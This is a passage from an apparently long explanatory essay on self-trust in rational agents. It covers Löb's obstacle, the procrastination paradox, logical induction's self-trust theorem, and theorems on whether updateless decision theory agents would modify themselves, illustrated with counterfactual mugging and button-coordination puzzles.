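The woman can avoid the obstacle by starting with stronger axioms than her later self will use. Let *T*₀ be the original axioms, and let *T*₁ be those axioms plus the principle that whatever is provable from *T*₀ is true. *T*₂ adds the same principle about *T*₁, and so on. If she reasons from *T*₁ this morning and will reason from *T*₀ this evening, she can prove that her later self will open only the box with the prize. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the axioms she vouches for are weaker than her own.

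This works for one choice, but she loses a level each time she hands over to a later self. If she starts from *T*₃, she can hand over three times, and the last self can't vouch for any successor. She has to know at the start how many later selves she will need. Each later self can also prove less than the one before, although people usually hope that thinking longer will let them prove more.

Researchers say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it aren't motivated to remove it from their later selves. Reasoning from *T*₃ doesn't tile, because an agent who does so would have to replace *T*₃ with something weaker before she could trust her successor.

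### The procrastination paradox

To avoid running out of levels, one could let every agent-moment in an endless series trust whatever the next one proves. Yudkowsky described in 2013 how such trust can go wrong, in what he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose someone has to post a letter. Any day will do, and there is no last day. Each day she may post the letter or leave it until tomorrow, but she may do either only if she can prove that the letter will eventually be posted. If both are allowed, she prefers to leave it. She reasons as follows:

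1. Tomorrow I will be able to post the letter, and I will be able to prove that posting it works. So tomorrow I will have at least one permitted action, and I will take a permitted action.
2. I will do so only if I have proved that the letter will eventually be posted.
3. Whatever I prove tomorrow is true.
4. So if I leave the letter today, it will eventually be posted, and I may leave it.

She can repeat this argument every day, so she always has a proof that the letter will be posted but never posts it. The steps are valid, so one premise must be false, and the only doubtful one is that her later proofs will be true.

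The woman with the letter only relies on her later self to have a good reason for whatever she does, but that later self relies on the next day's self in the same way and has no other reason for what she does. Unlike the naive chooser who kept putting off a chore, the woman needn't be biased towards the present or predict which day she will post the letter.

A deadline removes the problem, because she has to post the letter on the last day and her earlier selves were therefore right to count on her. Weaker successors also prevent it, because someone who starts from *T*₃ can put the letter off only three times. The limit on how often she can hand over the task looked like a defect, but it also ensures that she eventually posts the letter.

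### Changing the notion of proof or knowledge

Another option is to let the machine act whenever it can prove that its condition is provable. Weaver shows that this would handle the assistant's report and the very long proof, but not every case. Suppose the condition is that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The machine can prove that each instance of this is provable. If a given number doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check will confirm that. If it does, the axioms are inconsistent and prove everything. But the general condition is that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. It can't prove that the general condition is provable either, so the looser rule doesn't let it act.

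Weaver proposes adding the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. In his system, one may infer from φ that φ is assertible, but no general rule allows the reverse inference. With this restriction, the system proves a single statement that everything provable in it is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, no false statement of arithmetic is provable in the system, or even provably assertible.

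The machine could then trust its assistant's proofs without checking them, but it would learn only that its condition is assertible. We would have to decide that this is a good enough reason to act. The machine also can't prove that contradictions are never assertible, because that would let it prove the system consistent. And Weaver can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

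Ahrenbach finds that Löb's theorem also causes problems for the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. The proof above still works with "provable" replaced by "believed" if the agent can consider sentences about her own beliefs, believes everything provable in the logic, believes what follows from her other beliefs, and, whenever she believes something, believes that she believes it. The standard logic of belief also has a law that she never believes a contradiction. She therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", because she takes the first half to be false. By Löb's theorem, she then believes a contradiction, which violates the law. In the standard logic of knowledge, she knows of every statement that if she knows it, it is true, so by Löb's theorem she knows every statement.

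Ahrenbach's two new logics avoid Löb's theorem by dropping the assumption that a person who believes or knows something always believes or knows that she does. In one, she believes φ only if her beliefs are consistent with her knowing φ. In the other, only what she knows must be consistent with her knowing φ, which is a weaker condition. Her knowledge is still always true, and she knows that it is. She may be unsure what she believes, like the person with the coin who couldn't tell whether she was already certain of heads.

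But Ahrenbach's logics don't escape all the paradoxes of self-reference. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" still leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. So she doesn't know it, which makes it true. This proves the sentence, and in these logics she knows everything provable, so she does know it. This is a version of the knower paradox, and it doesn't depend on her knowing what she knows. Ahrenbach could avoid it by excluding such sentences, but he objects to the standard logics because they work only if one excludes them. His rules for belief don't lead to this contradiction, since a belief can be false.

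The strict woman with the boxes cannot drop the assumption either. For her, knowing something means having a proof of it, and anyone with a proof can check it and so prove that she has one.

### A market in unproved sentences

All of these agents want a guarantee that their later selves' conclusions are true, unlike the woman who was content with a 90 per cent chance. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors.

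Showing this requires a theory of how an agent can assign probabilities to its own later beliefs. One approach uses "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let a computation look up the output of any computation, including itself. Demski (2024) objects in *Seeking Collaborators* that an agent with such a device could foresee in detail what its successor would do, so the approach can't explain how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee in detail.

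In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a theory that does not assume this kind of foresight. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a slow, mechanical process publishes theorems as it proves them. The reasoner's task is to predict which sentences the process will prove and which it will refute, giving high probabilities to the former and low ones to the latter well before the process reaches them.

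Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.7, it has to buy and sell shares in that sentence at 70 cents. It trades with programs, called traders, that place orders based on the prices so far.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence appears among the published theorems, each share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents per share. It can lose only what it spent before the theorem appeared, but its gains have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. To define this, they value each trader's holdings every day under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is compatible with the theorems published so far and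 with the basic rules for words like "and" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit.

A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, spending $5. If a theorem then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the trader's shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

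A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing power can exploit its prices. The time a trader takes to work out its orders on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. This standard is a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the usual rule is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that you don't know can already make a Dutch book against you. Under that rule, the woman with the boxes is irrational if she doesn't know the ten-thousandth digit of π.

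The 2016 paper shows that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget, and finds prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The combined gain on day *n* is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total never reaches $1.

Such prices exist because traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Suppose a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. The trader would profit at every price, because the sentence would be true whenever the trader bought and false whenever it sold. But a trader who has to change gradually from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. As the days pass, a logical inductor's prices for such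 sentences approach 50 cents.

If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to sentences such as "this digit is a 7" when it hasn't had time to calculate the digit. The woman with the boxes arrived at her one half in the same way.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its own axioms. For any rule that calculates a length from the number of the day, however fast the lengths grow, the reasoner's probability that no proof up to that length reaches a contradiction approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this isn't impressive by itself, since someone could assume that every set of axioms is consistent until proved otherwise. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent axioms long before anyone finds a contradiction in them. Gödel's theorem still applies. If the axioms are consistent,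 the reasoner's probability that they will never lead to a contradiction, however long the proof, stays below 1 even in the limit.

### The self-trust theorem

Over time, a logical inductor comes to satisfy a version of the averaging rule that the patient with the medical test obeyed. The probability it gives a sentence today approaches the average probability it expects to give that sentence later, so it does not keep giving a sentence a low probability while expecting to give it a high one tomorrow.

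The self-trust theorem is about particular later beliefs. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a list of sentences, with one for each day, and *p*₁, *p*₂, … a list of thresholds, such as 0.9 every day. Let *f*(*n*) be a day after day *n*. *H*ₙ is 1 if the reasoner's probability for φₙ on day *f*(*n*) is clearly above *p*ₙ, 0 if it isn't above *p*ₙ, and somewhere in between if it is only just above. Write Eₙ for what the reasoner expects on day *n*, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

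Eₙ(φₙ × *H*ₙ) ≳ *p*ₙ × Eₙ(*H*ₙ),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The theorem requires that a program can write out the sentences quickly and work out the thresholds quickly from the prices so far. Dividing by Eₙ(*H*ₙ) gives the rough version:

*P*_now(φ | *P*_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

The reasoner's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above *p*, is at least about *p*. This has the same form as Total Trust, the inequality that Dorst and colleagues showed is equivalent to being willing to let someone decide for you.

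It holds because a trader could exploit a violation. Suppose, with invented prices, that "φ's later price will be above 90 cents" costs 25 cents today, while "φ is true and its later price will be above 90 cents" costs 20. Conditional on a later price above 90 cents, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of only 20/25, or 0.8. A trader buys one share of the 20-cent sentence and sells nine tenths of a share of the 25-cent one. If φ's price later goes above 90 cents, the trader also sells one share of φ.

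| Cents | Later price above 90 | Later price not above 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys "φ is true and its price will be high" | −20 | −20 |
| Sells 0.9 of "its price will be high" | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| Pays out on "its price will be high" | −90 | 0 |
| Sells φ at the later price | more than +90 | 0 |
| Total | more than +2.5 | +2.5 |

If the later price is high, the share the trader bought first is worth exactly as much as the share of φ it sold, so the trader profits whether or not φ is true. If the reasoner kept making this kind of mistake, the trader could repeat these trades forever, so a logical inductor has to stop making such mistakes.

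*H*ₙ changes gradually because the theorem would otherwise be false. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the reasoner learned that its later probability for φ would be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that φ is false, however strongly its later self believed φ. With a gradual *H*ₙ, the reasoner can trust its later beliefs in general and still correct them where it can see that self-reference will make them wrong.

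The reasoner can have opinions about its later probabilities without calculating them, by considering a sentence that describes the calculation. For example, if *f*(*n*) is 2ⁿ, then on day 30 the reasoner can bet on prices it will set more than a billion days later. Unlike the strict woman with the boxes, it can expect its later conclusions to be right without knowing what they will be.

### How much the theorem establishes

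The theorem guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. If someone changed a logical inductor's prices on the first million days to nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues say that nobody can calculate in general how long it takes to learn well, and that their algorithm is far too slow to use. The woman with the boxes therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust what she will think this evening about a single digit. At most, the theorem describes an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

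The theorem is also weak when the later belief becomes less and less likely. If Eₙ(*H*ₙ) shrinks to zero, so does the right-hand side of the inequality, which then holds in the limit whatever the reasoner thinks about φ. The theorem therefore gives no reassurance to a reasoner worried about rare but disastrous errors in its later thinking.

Even a reasoner that has finished learning has only belief trust. A logical inductor might correctly predict that its later beliefs will be accurate and that its later self will act against them, like the patient who expected to act against her test result. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that logical induction is not a method for making decisions. It can't even choose what to think about, so someone who cared about only one conjecture couldn't direct it to work on that one.

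To turn its beliefs into choices, an agent also has to judge what would happen if it took each action, including those it won't take. If the agent follows a fixed program, "I take this action" is a false mathematical statement for every action it won't take, and the agent has to ask what would follow if that statement were true. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give reasonable answers as long as nobody has refuted the statement, but they have no proof of this.

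The woman with the letter could still procrastinate. If each of her selves gives "the letter will be posted one day" a probability of 0.95, they all agree, and she satisfies the inequality. A trader that bet against the sentence couldn't count on being paid, because at any point the letter could still be posted later.

### Proofs or probabilities?

In a comment on his post, Demski says he has lost interest in proof-based approaches to tiling. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that the solutions look much less suspicious than the devices needed to get round Löb's theorem. He also thinks maximising expected value describes agents better than acting on proofs does. He would rather prove that a whole system is safe under reasonable assumptions than require a proof of safety for every action, and he would then check what happens if those assumptions are slightly wrong.

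The woman with the boxes needed only a rough estimate of her later self's reliability, but a defender of proofs can answer that small risks add up. If each hand-over to a successor has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that a hundred in a row go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Someone who wants to be sure that a distant successor will still have some property therefore needs more than a high degree of trust at each step. Proofs would remove this risk only if the axioms were sound and described the world correctly, and by Löb's theorem an agent can't prove in general that its own axioms are sound.

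Demski still thinks reasoning similar to Löb's theorem may help explain how agents can cooperate, though he hopes to replace the theorem there with a related result called Payor's lemma. He reports that a limited tiling result exists for a decision theory based on logical induction. He hopes to improve on it, partly by drawing on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that its initial beliefs recommend.

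## Self-trust in updateless decision theory

An agent who conditions on what she learns can refuse to carry out a plan she approved of, even if her preferences haven't changed and she has made no mistake. The best-known case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. You know these rules before the toss.

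In advance, a plan to pay on heads is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45,

and a plan to refuse is worth 0. But after heads, paying is worth −10 and refusing is still worth 0, so an agent who has conditioned on heads refuses.

The proof that conditioning preserves plans doesn't apply here, because the plans to pay and to refuse prescribe different actions only after heads but have different outcomes after tails. Paying is better by 45, with heads contributing −5 and tails contributing 50, but an agent who has seen heads no longer counts the 50.

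She may therefore want to bind herself early. An Alignment Forum post works out when followers of the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), would do so. CDT counts only what an act would cause, while EDT values an act by what the agent should expect if she learns that she will do it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is in the last column of the table.

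| When she decides whether to pay on heads | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega studies her | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After Omega has studied her, before she sees the coin | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After she sees heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the second row, the follower of CDT thinks her decision comes too late to influence Omega's prediction. The follower of EDT still expects the prediction to match whatever she decides, so before the toss she would accept a device that forced her to pay on heads. This means she lacks self-trust relative to that commitment. The follower of CDT turns down the same offer at this stage, so she has self-trust but expects to get nothing.

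These verdicts depend on the agent being sure that she isn't part of Omega's prediction. If Omega predicts people by simulating them in detail, someone who seems to see heads may be the real person after heads or a simulated one after tails. Suppose she thinks these are equally likely and wants the real person to have the money. Then paying is again worth 45 to her, and she can pay while still conditioning on what she sees.

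A follower of UDT pays anyway. She asks what she would have wanted to commit to if she had considered this situation beforehand. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of this as maximising the total welfare of one's possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100. A natural objection is that the self who sees tails doesn't exist once the coin has landed heads, and someone who thinks rationality concerns only the present moment will see no reason to pay for her. A defender of UDT can reply that agents who pay get $45 on average and agents who refuse get nothing.

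### One response or a whole plan

Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 and revised it in 2010. In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent in situation *o* chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E(*u* | my response to *o* is *a*),

where *u* is her utility and E uses her initial probabilities. The formula for EDT is the same except that it also conditions on being in *o*. After heads, the follower of UDT 1.0 compares "I pay on heads", worth 45, with "I refuse on heads", worth 0. She can see how the coin landed, and she uses this to tell which response she has to choose. She doesn't use it to change the weights of heads and tails.

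The choice of probabilities often makes no difference. The walker turns back under cloud whether she uses the probabilities she had at the hut or the ones she has at the pass.

The two methods give different advice when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do. In an example from Alignment Forum, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she loses 20 if he steals and another 50 if she retaliates. Bob will certainly steal if she wouldn't retaliate, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that he will steal if she would. Alice therefore loses 0.1 × 70 = 7 on average if she is ready to retaliate, and 20 if she lets thefts go. Once Bob has stolen, however, retaliating only adds to her losses, so CDT recommends letting the theft go, while UDT recommends carrying out the threat.

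Wei Dai revised the theory because an agent following UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent who presses either a red or a green button. Someone then erases her memory of the choice, tells her that this is her second turn, and asks her to press again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. She knows all of this throughout.

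Let *q* be her initial probability that her other press is red. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*). Red is better when 5*q* > 10(1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green only $2. An agent who starts with this probability for both turns will press red twice and get $5, although she knows that pressing green twice would pay $10. Her pessimism proves accurate because on each turn she responds reasonably to what she expects to do on the other.

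The trouble arises only because she knows which turn it is. If the two turns looked identical to her, she would respond the same way on both, and she would compare $10 for green with $5 for red. Coordination can also fail between selves who never both exist. In an example from the Alignment Forum, an agent sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If she thinks her counterpart is more than two-thirds likely to take the $10, then under UDT 1.0 she should take it too.

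UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing all the responses together. The agent picks the plan π with the highest value of

E(*u* | my plan is π),

again by her initial probabilities, and does whatever it prescribes. At the buttons there are four plans. Green twice is worth 10, red twice is worth 5 and the two mixed plans are worth 0, so she presses green twice.

### Would she rewire herself?

Demski and colleagues wanted to show that UDT tiles, meaning that agents that follow it have no reason to turn themselves into something else. They knew of no published theorem proving this, and they present their own results as mathematical sketches.

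Suppose the agent at the buttons has two more options on her first turn. She can press green and rewire herself to press green on her second turn too, or she can press green and only pretend to rewire herself. A follower of UDT 1.0 who thinks her second press has an 80 per cent chance of being red values the rewiring at 10 and her best ordinary option at 4. She would rewire herself, so UDT 1.0 can't tile in every problem.

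For UDT 1.1, it is enough to assume Policy Fairness, which means that two plans with the same effective policy are worth the same. A plan's effective policy is a plan with the same outward behaviour but no rewiring. It replaces any rewiring with pretending to rewire, and specifies the action that the rewiring would have forced. For example, the effective policy of "press green, rewire, and press red if nothing stops me" is "press green, pretend to rewire, and press green".

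Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. Any plan that includes rewiring has an effective policy that is worth just as much and contains no rewiring, so the plan can't be strictly better than every plan without rewiring. A follower of UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify herself.

This involves hardly any trust, because a single comparison settles both presses and leaves the agent nothing to decide on her second turn. She could repeat the comparison then and would get the same answer, but she never has to judge how another agent-moment will choose. Demski and colleagues make the same complaint and turn to UDT 1.0 because its follower chooses each response while still unsure of the others.

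Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 and assumes Policy Coordination, which rules out the trap with the buttons. Policy Coordination requires that if some plan is at least as good as the agent's actual plan, then each of that plan's responses, valued on its own, is at least as good as her actual response. The pessimist at the buttons violates this condition. Pressing green twice is a better plan than pressing red twice, but she values each press of green, on its own, at 2 and each press of red at 4.

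The proof assumes, for contradiction, that in some situation the agent strictly prefers rewiring herself to every ordinary action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective policy of her plan is as good as the plan. Policy Coordination then implies that this policy's response in that situation is at least as good as rewiring. But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the assumption.

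The theorem holds, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The agent trusts herself because Policy Coordination guarantees that her way of valuing single responses never leads her away from a better plan, not because she has considered how she makes decisions. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good."

### Knowing the rule but not the action

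Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from more modest materials. The agent knows that she follows UDT 1.0 and reasons from that. Call the situation in which she could modify herself "now" and the situation whose response she would change "later", although the mathematics doesn't mention time. The "argmax" in two of the names below is whichever option has the highest value. The theorem has five assumptions:

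- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each modification changes her response in exactly one other situation, and it can't force a further modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Modifying herself is worth the same as pretending to, given that she would do the forced action later anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Consider the best combination of an action now and an action later. Supposing that she will do "the later action in the best combination", without knowing which action that is, she must expect at least as much as she would if the action were named.
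- *Action Coordination.* She is certain that the later action in the best combination is also the later action that looks best by itself.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* She is certain that, in each situation, she does whatever looks best by itself.

The proof starts with an arbitrary modification and shows that an ordinary action is at least as good:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as pretending now and doing the forced action later.
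2. Pretending is an ordinary action, so this is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, followed by the same forced action.
3. This in turn is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, on the supposition that she will later do "the later action in the best combination".
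5. By Action Coordination, she can replace that description with "the later action that looks best by itself" without changing the value.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she is already certain that she will do what looks best by itself. Supposing it adds nothing, so what remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The fourth step is the important one. In the first three, the agent compares particular actions. From the fourth on, she refers to her later action only by a description, and she can accept the rest of the argument without knowing which action fits it. This is what the Vingean principle requires, and knowing how she will choose is enough for her not to interfere with the choice.

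In the button problem, Action Coordination has much the same effect as Policy Coordination. The best combination is green twice, but if the agent thinks her first press was probably red, then red looks best for the second press taken alone, and the assumption fails. Action Coordination is at least compatible with a problem like this one. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues give in an appendix, requires that learning one response never changes which other response is best. No beliefs about the buttons can satisfy that requirement, because the better press is always the one that matches the other. Demski and colleagues consider the later version an improvement.

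### The price of the fourth step

Faith in Joint Argmax concerns what an agent expects before she has worked out which option is best, so it is more than the truism that the best option is at least as good as any other.

A chess player has thirty legal moves. If she went through them one by one, she would give the best a 70 per cent chance of winning. She hasn't done so yet, and she thinks that whatever move she settles on will give her a 60 per cent chance. She violates the assumption, and she doesn't fully trust herself. If someone names the best move and offers to make her play it, she will consider it, put her chances at 70 per cent and accept, even though she would have found and played the same move without help.

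To avoid this, she has to know in advance what her best move is worth, or else overestimate it. Demski and colleagues admit this weakness. Occasionally someone does know the value first, as when a person solving a chess problem headed "White to play and mate in three" knows that her best move wins before she has found it. Players in real games aren't told what their best move is worth.

In the button problem, the agent can't know the value without knowing the action. The best combination pays $10, so if she presses green now, she can expect the full $10 only if she is certain she will press green later. Faith in Joint Argmax therefore gives her complete action foresight in the problem that separates the two versions of UDT. Theorem 3 describes trust without foresight only in problems where several later actions might have the top value.

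An agent who overestimates her future choices also satisfies the assumption. If a chess player wrongly thinks the move she has not yet chosen will give her a 90 per cent chance of winning, she will not prefer a move that gives her 70 per cent. The theorem therefore applies to agents whether or not their confidence is justified. It shows that the agent does not want to interfere with her future choice, but not whether interfering would be right.

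Knowledge of Decision Procedure is demanding too, because it requires certainty. The walker who has a 20 per cent chance of getting her sum wrong in thin air doesn't meet it, because she knows which rule she is trying to follow but can't be sure she will follow it. The formulas also use the same initial probabilities and utility function in every situation, so the later self has the same goals and starting opinions as the earlier one. None of the three theorems therefore applies to the woman who wants more chocolate today than she planned yesterday.

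Demski and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. First, the agent has expectations about her own expectations, which ordinary probability theory can't handle without risking contradiction. They point to a framework that Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2013 to avoid this, but no computer could carry it out. Second, the limits on self-modification are severe. They think it should be possible to relax these considerably, though not entirely if the agent has to learn from experience. A permanent change to her behaviour has effects that go on forever, so she will never have seen enough of them to judge it.

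Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), is more realistic about self-modification because it allows any action to disrupt the agent's computation. Most threats to a person's later judgement are side effects of actions taken for other reasons. Someone who stays up late to finish a job, for example, may make worse decisions the next day.

### Fair problems

All of these theorems need a fairness assumption, because otherwise the world could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues follow Yudkowsky in calling a problem fair if an agent's success depends only on how rational it is. For example, it would be fair to punish agents for walking east, since they could walk another way, but unfair to punish a program for being written in C++ instead of Python.

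Policy Fairness turns this idea into a claim about outward behaviour, but we can imagine exceptions. Suppose an eccentric pays $1 million to anyone who really rewires herself and nothing to anyone who pretends. Rewiring and pretending have the same effective policy but very different values. A sensible agent would rewire herself, so wanting to do so can't always be a sign of irrationality.

Fine-Grained Fairness also excludes some ordinary situations. In one version of the example with two boxes, the evening's calculation lowered the woman's payoff by 5. A note that said "red" was worth 5 to her because it spared her the work. If she only pretends to write the note, does the work and then opens the red box, she can expect 5 − 5 = 0. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two values, 5 and 0, to be equal. It assumes that the payoff lost to thinking is the same whether she decides now or later,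 so it leaves out one of the most common reasons for deciding early, which is to avoid work.

An agent that is unwilling to modify itself may still choose badly, as the blackmail case illustrated. Demski and colleagues propose tiling as a condition of rationality because, they argue, a theory that recommends switching to another theory is "in some sense inconsistent." This is plausible for fair problems, but meeting the condition does little to support a theory, even though failing it can count against one.

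In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) builds a version of fairness into the definition of a decision problem. A problem runs a decision procedure in one or more situations and produces a world, which may also depend on chance. The procedure affects that world only through its answers, so two procedures that give the same answers are treated the same even if their code differs. A good procedure is roughly one that gets high expected utility across a wide range of such problems.

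The definition lets us ask whether a given agent can face a given problem at all. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Most people agree that a follower of CDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. But if she knows that she follows CDT, she can't both believe the statistics and think they apply to her. If everyone reasons as she does, everyone smokes, so smoking isn't a sign of the lesion. If only she reasons this way, her own smoking isn't a sign of it. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of a problem and then criticise her answer.

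He contrasts this with a version of Newcomb's problem that uses transparent boxes. Suppose the small box always holds $100, and Omega puts $1,000 in the large one only if he predicts that you would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. If you see that it is full, CDT and EDT advise taking both boxes, and UDT advises leaving the small one. Agents who would take both find the large box empty and get $100, while those who would leave the small one get $1,000. An agent who would take both never faces the choice with a full large box, but Omega can still work out what she would do, so one can put her into the problem and see how she fares.

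*Coherent Care* states the requirement that an agent's beliefs fit the problem in two ways. In the first version, her probabilities after each observation must match how often things really happen after that observation when an agent like her faces the problem. This allows Omega to ask what she would do if she saw a full box, even though she never will. In the second version, she must also be right about whether she is in the real world or in Omega's imagination. Omega may then imagine only agents who know they might be imaginary, and such agents can often find the best choice by conditioning.

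If we judge agents by their average results, UDT is optimal on every problem that meets the first requirement. Demski prefers this requirement because it seems to allow more problems, but he says he could come to think the two are equally general. Much of the case for UDT therefore depends on which of the two definitions of fairness one accepts.

### Is UDT 1.1 the same as dynamic consistency?

A follower of UDT 1.1 always carries out the plan she ranked first. She may therefore seem to be the dynamically consistent agent of economics, and UDT 1.0 may seem to be a weaker, more realistic form of the same thing.

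Whether the first comparison holds depends on what counts as her later preference. After heads, the follower of UDT 1.1 still ranks paying above refusing if she uses her initial probabilities. This makes her dynamically consistent, but only trivially, because a ranking that always uses the same probabilities can't change. If her later preference instead uses the probabilities she has after seeing heads, paying is worth −10, so she is dynamically inconsistent, although she still pays.

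This makes her look like a resolute chooser, but she doesn't need to have made a plan or to remember one. Even if she first heard of Omega after the coin landed heads, she would still pay, as long as paying was the best policy given her initial probabilities.

Dynamic consistency doesn't require UDT either, since the walker is consistent and conditions on what she sees.

The comparison with UDT 1.0 is less apt. At the buttons, a follower of UDT 1.0 ranks green twice above red twice on both turns, so her ranking of whole plans is stable. She presses red because she chooses each response by its value given what she expects the other response to be. She lacks coordination between the two responses. If Policy Coordination holds and no two responses tie for best, her plan is better than every other, so it is also the plan UDT 1.1 recommends. If Policy Coordination doesn't hold, she can miss the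 best plan even though nothing about her has changed between the two turns.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in that an agent who follows it, like one who works backwards, doesn't have to rank every plan. But for each comparison she makes, she still has to consider everything she initially thought possible, including what she will do in all the other situations.

Hammond's argument for maximising expected utility requires an agent to treat each remaining part of a decision tree as a new problem. A follower of UDT doesn't do this, since she pays $10 on heads when Omega would have rewarded her on tails, but would keep the same $10 if the tails branch had never existed. She therefore can't use his argument to justify the expected utilities in her own formula. The exploitation argument doesn't help her either, because an updateless Frieda could rank plans by her own attitude to risk, gamble as she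 had planned and never pay for a lock. If followers of UDT should maximise expected utility over plans, they need a different argument for doing so.

### Whether one's selves may disagree

*Coherent Care* rejects attempts to end the dispute by saying that the theories answer different questions, and it attributes views like this to several philosophers. On such views, CDT and EDT identify the best act and UDT identifies the best plan, so refusing to pay could be the right act after heads even though it is better to be a person who pays.

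Part of the objection comes from an analogy with animals, whose parts generally serve related purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a heart pumps blood. Demski thinks a single agent's decisions should be related in the same way, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. A theory does set them against each other if it recommends both that an agent bind her later self and that her later self resist.

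One way to make this precise is to look at the preferences of every agent-moment that faces a choice in the problem. The agent is in conflict with herself if some other way of choosing would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. In the button problem, pressing green twice would be better for the agent at both turns, so pressing red twice fails this test.

Counterfactual mugging is harder, because paying does make things worse for the self who sees heads, if all she cares about is the money she will really have. Demski speculates that she may be allowed to care only about that. An agent can be unsure what she ultimately cares about, and for some agents the coin might bear on that question. Such an agent wants to do well in the world she is really in and learns from the coin which world that is, so she may refuse to pay without being at odds with herself. If the coin has nothing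 to do with what she cares about, she should pay. He says he hasn't worked out the details, but the proposal gives a principled answer to the person who saw no reason to pay for a self who doesn't exist, which is that she and the follower of UDT want different things.

### Where the initial probabilities come from

UDT tells an agent to do what her initial probabilities recommend, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. CDT and EDT need only her beliefs at the moment of choice (and, for CDT, her beliefs about causes). *Coherent Care* counts UDT's need for initial probabilities as a drawback. Each suitable problem has an optimal way of choosing that fits UDT, but no single way is optimal for all of them, because different problems call for different initial probabilities.

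Not updating is worse for an agent who is still working out what follows from what she knows. A logical inductor can start with nonsensical probabilities and recover, since later ones replace them. An agent who kept acting on the first probabilities would not benefit from the recovery. Demski and colleagues hope that such an agent could act as if she had updated whenever this was to her advantage, and they illustrate this with a second version of counterfactual mugging.

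This time Omega's coin is biased, and every possible bias is equally likely at the start. Omega tosses the coin a few times to let you estimate the bias, then makes the toss that counts. Suppose the trial tosses lead you to estimate a 95 per cent chance of heads. The right choice depends on how Omega decides whether to reward you on tails.

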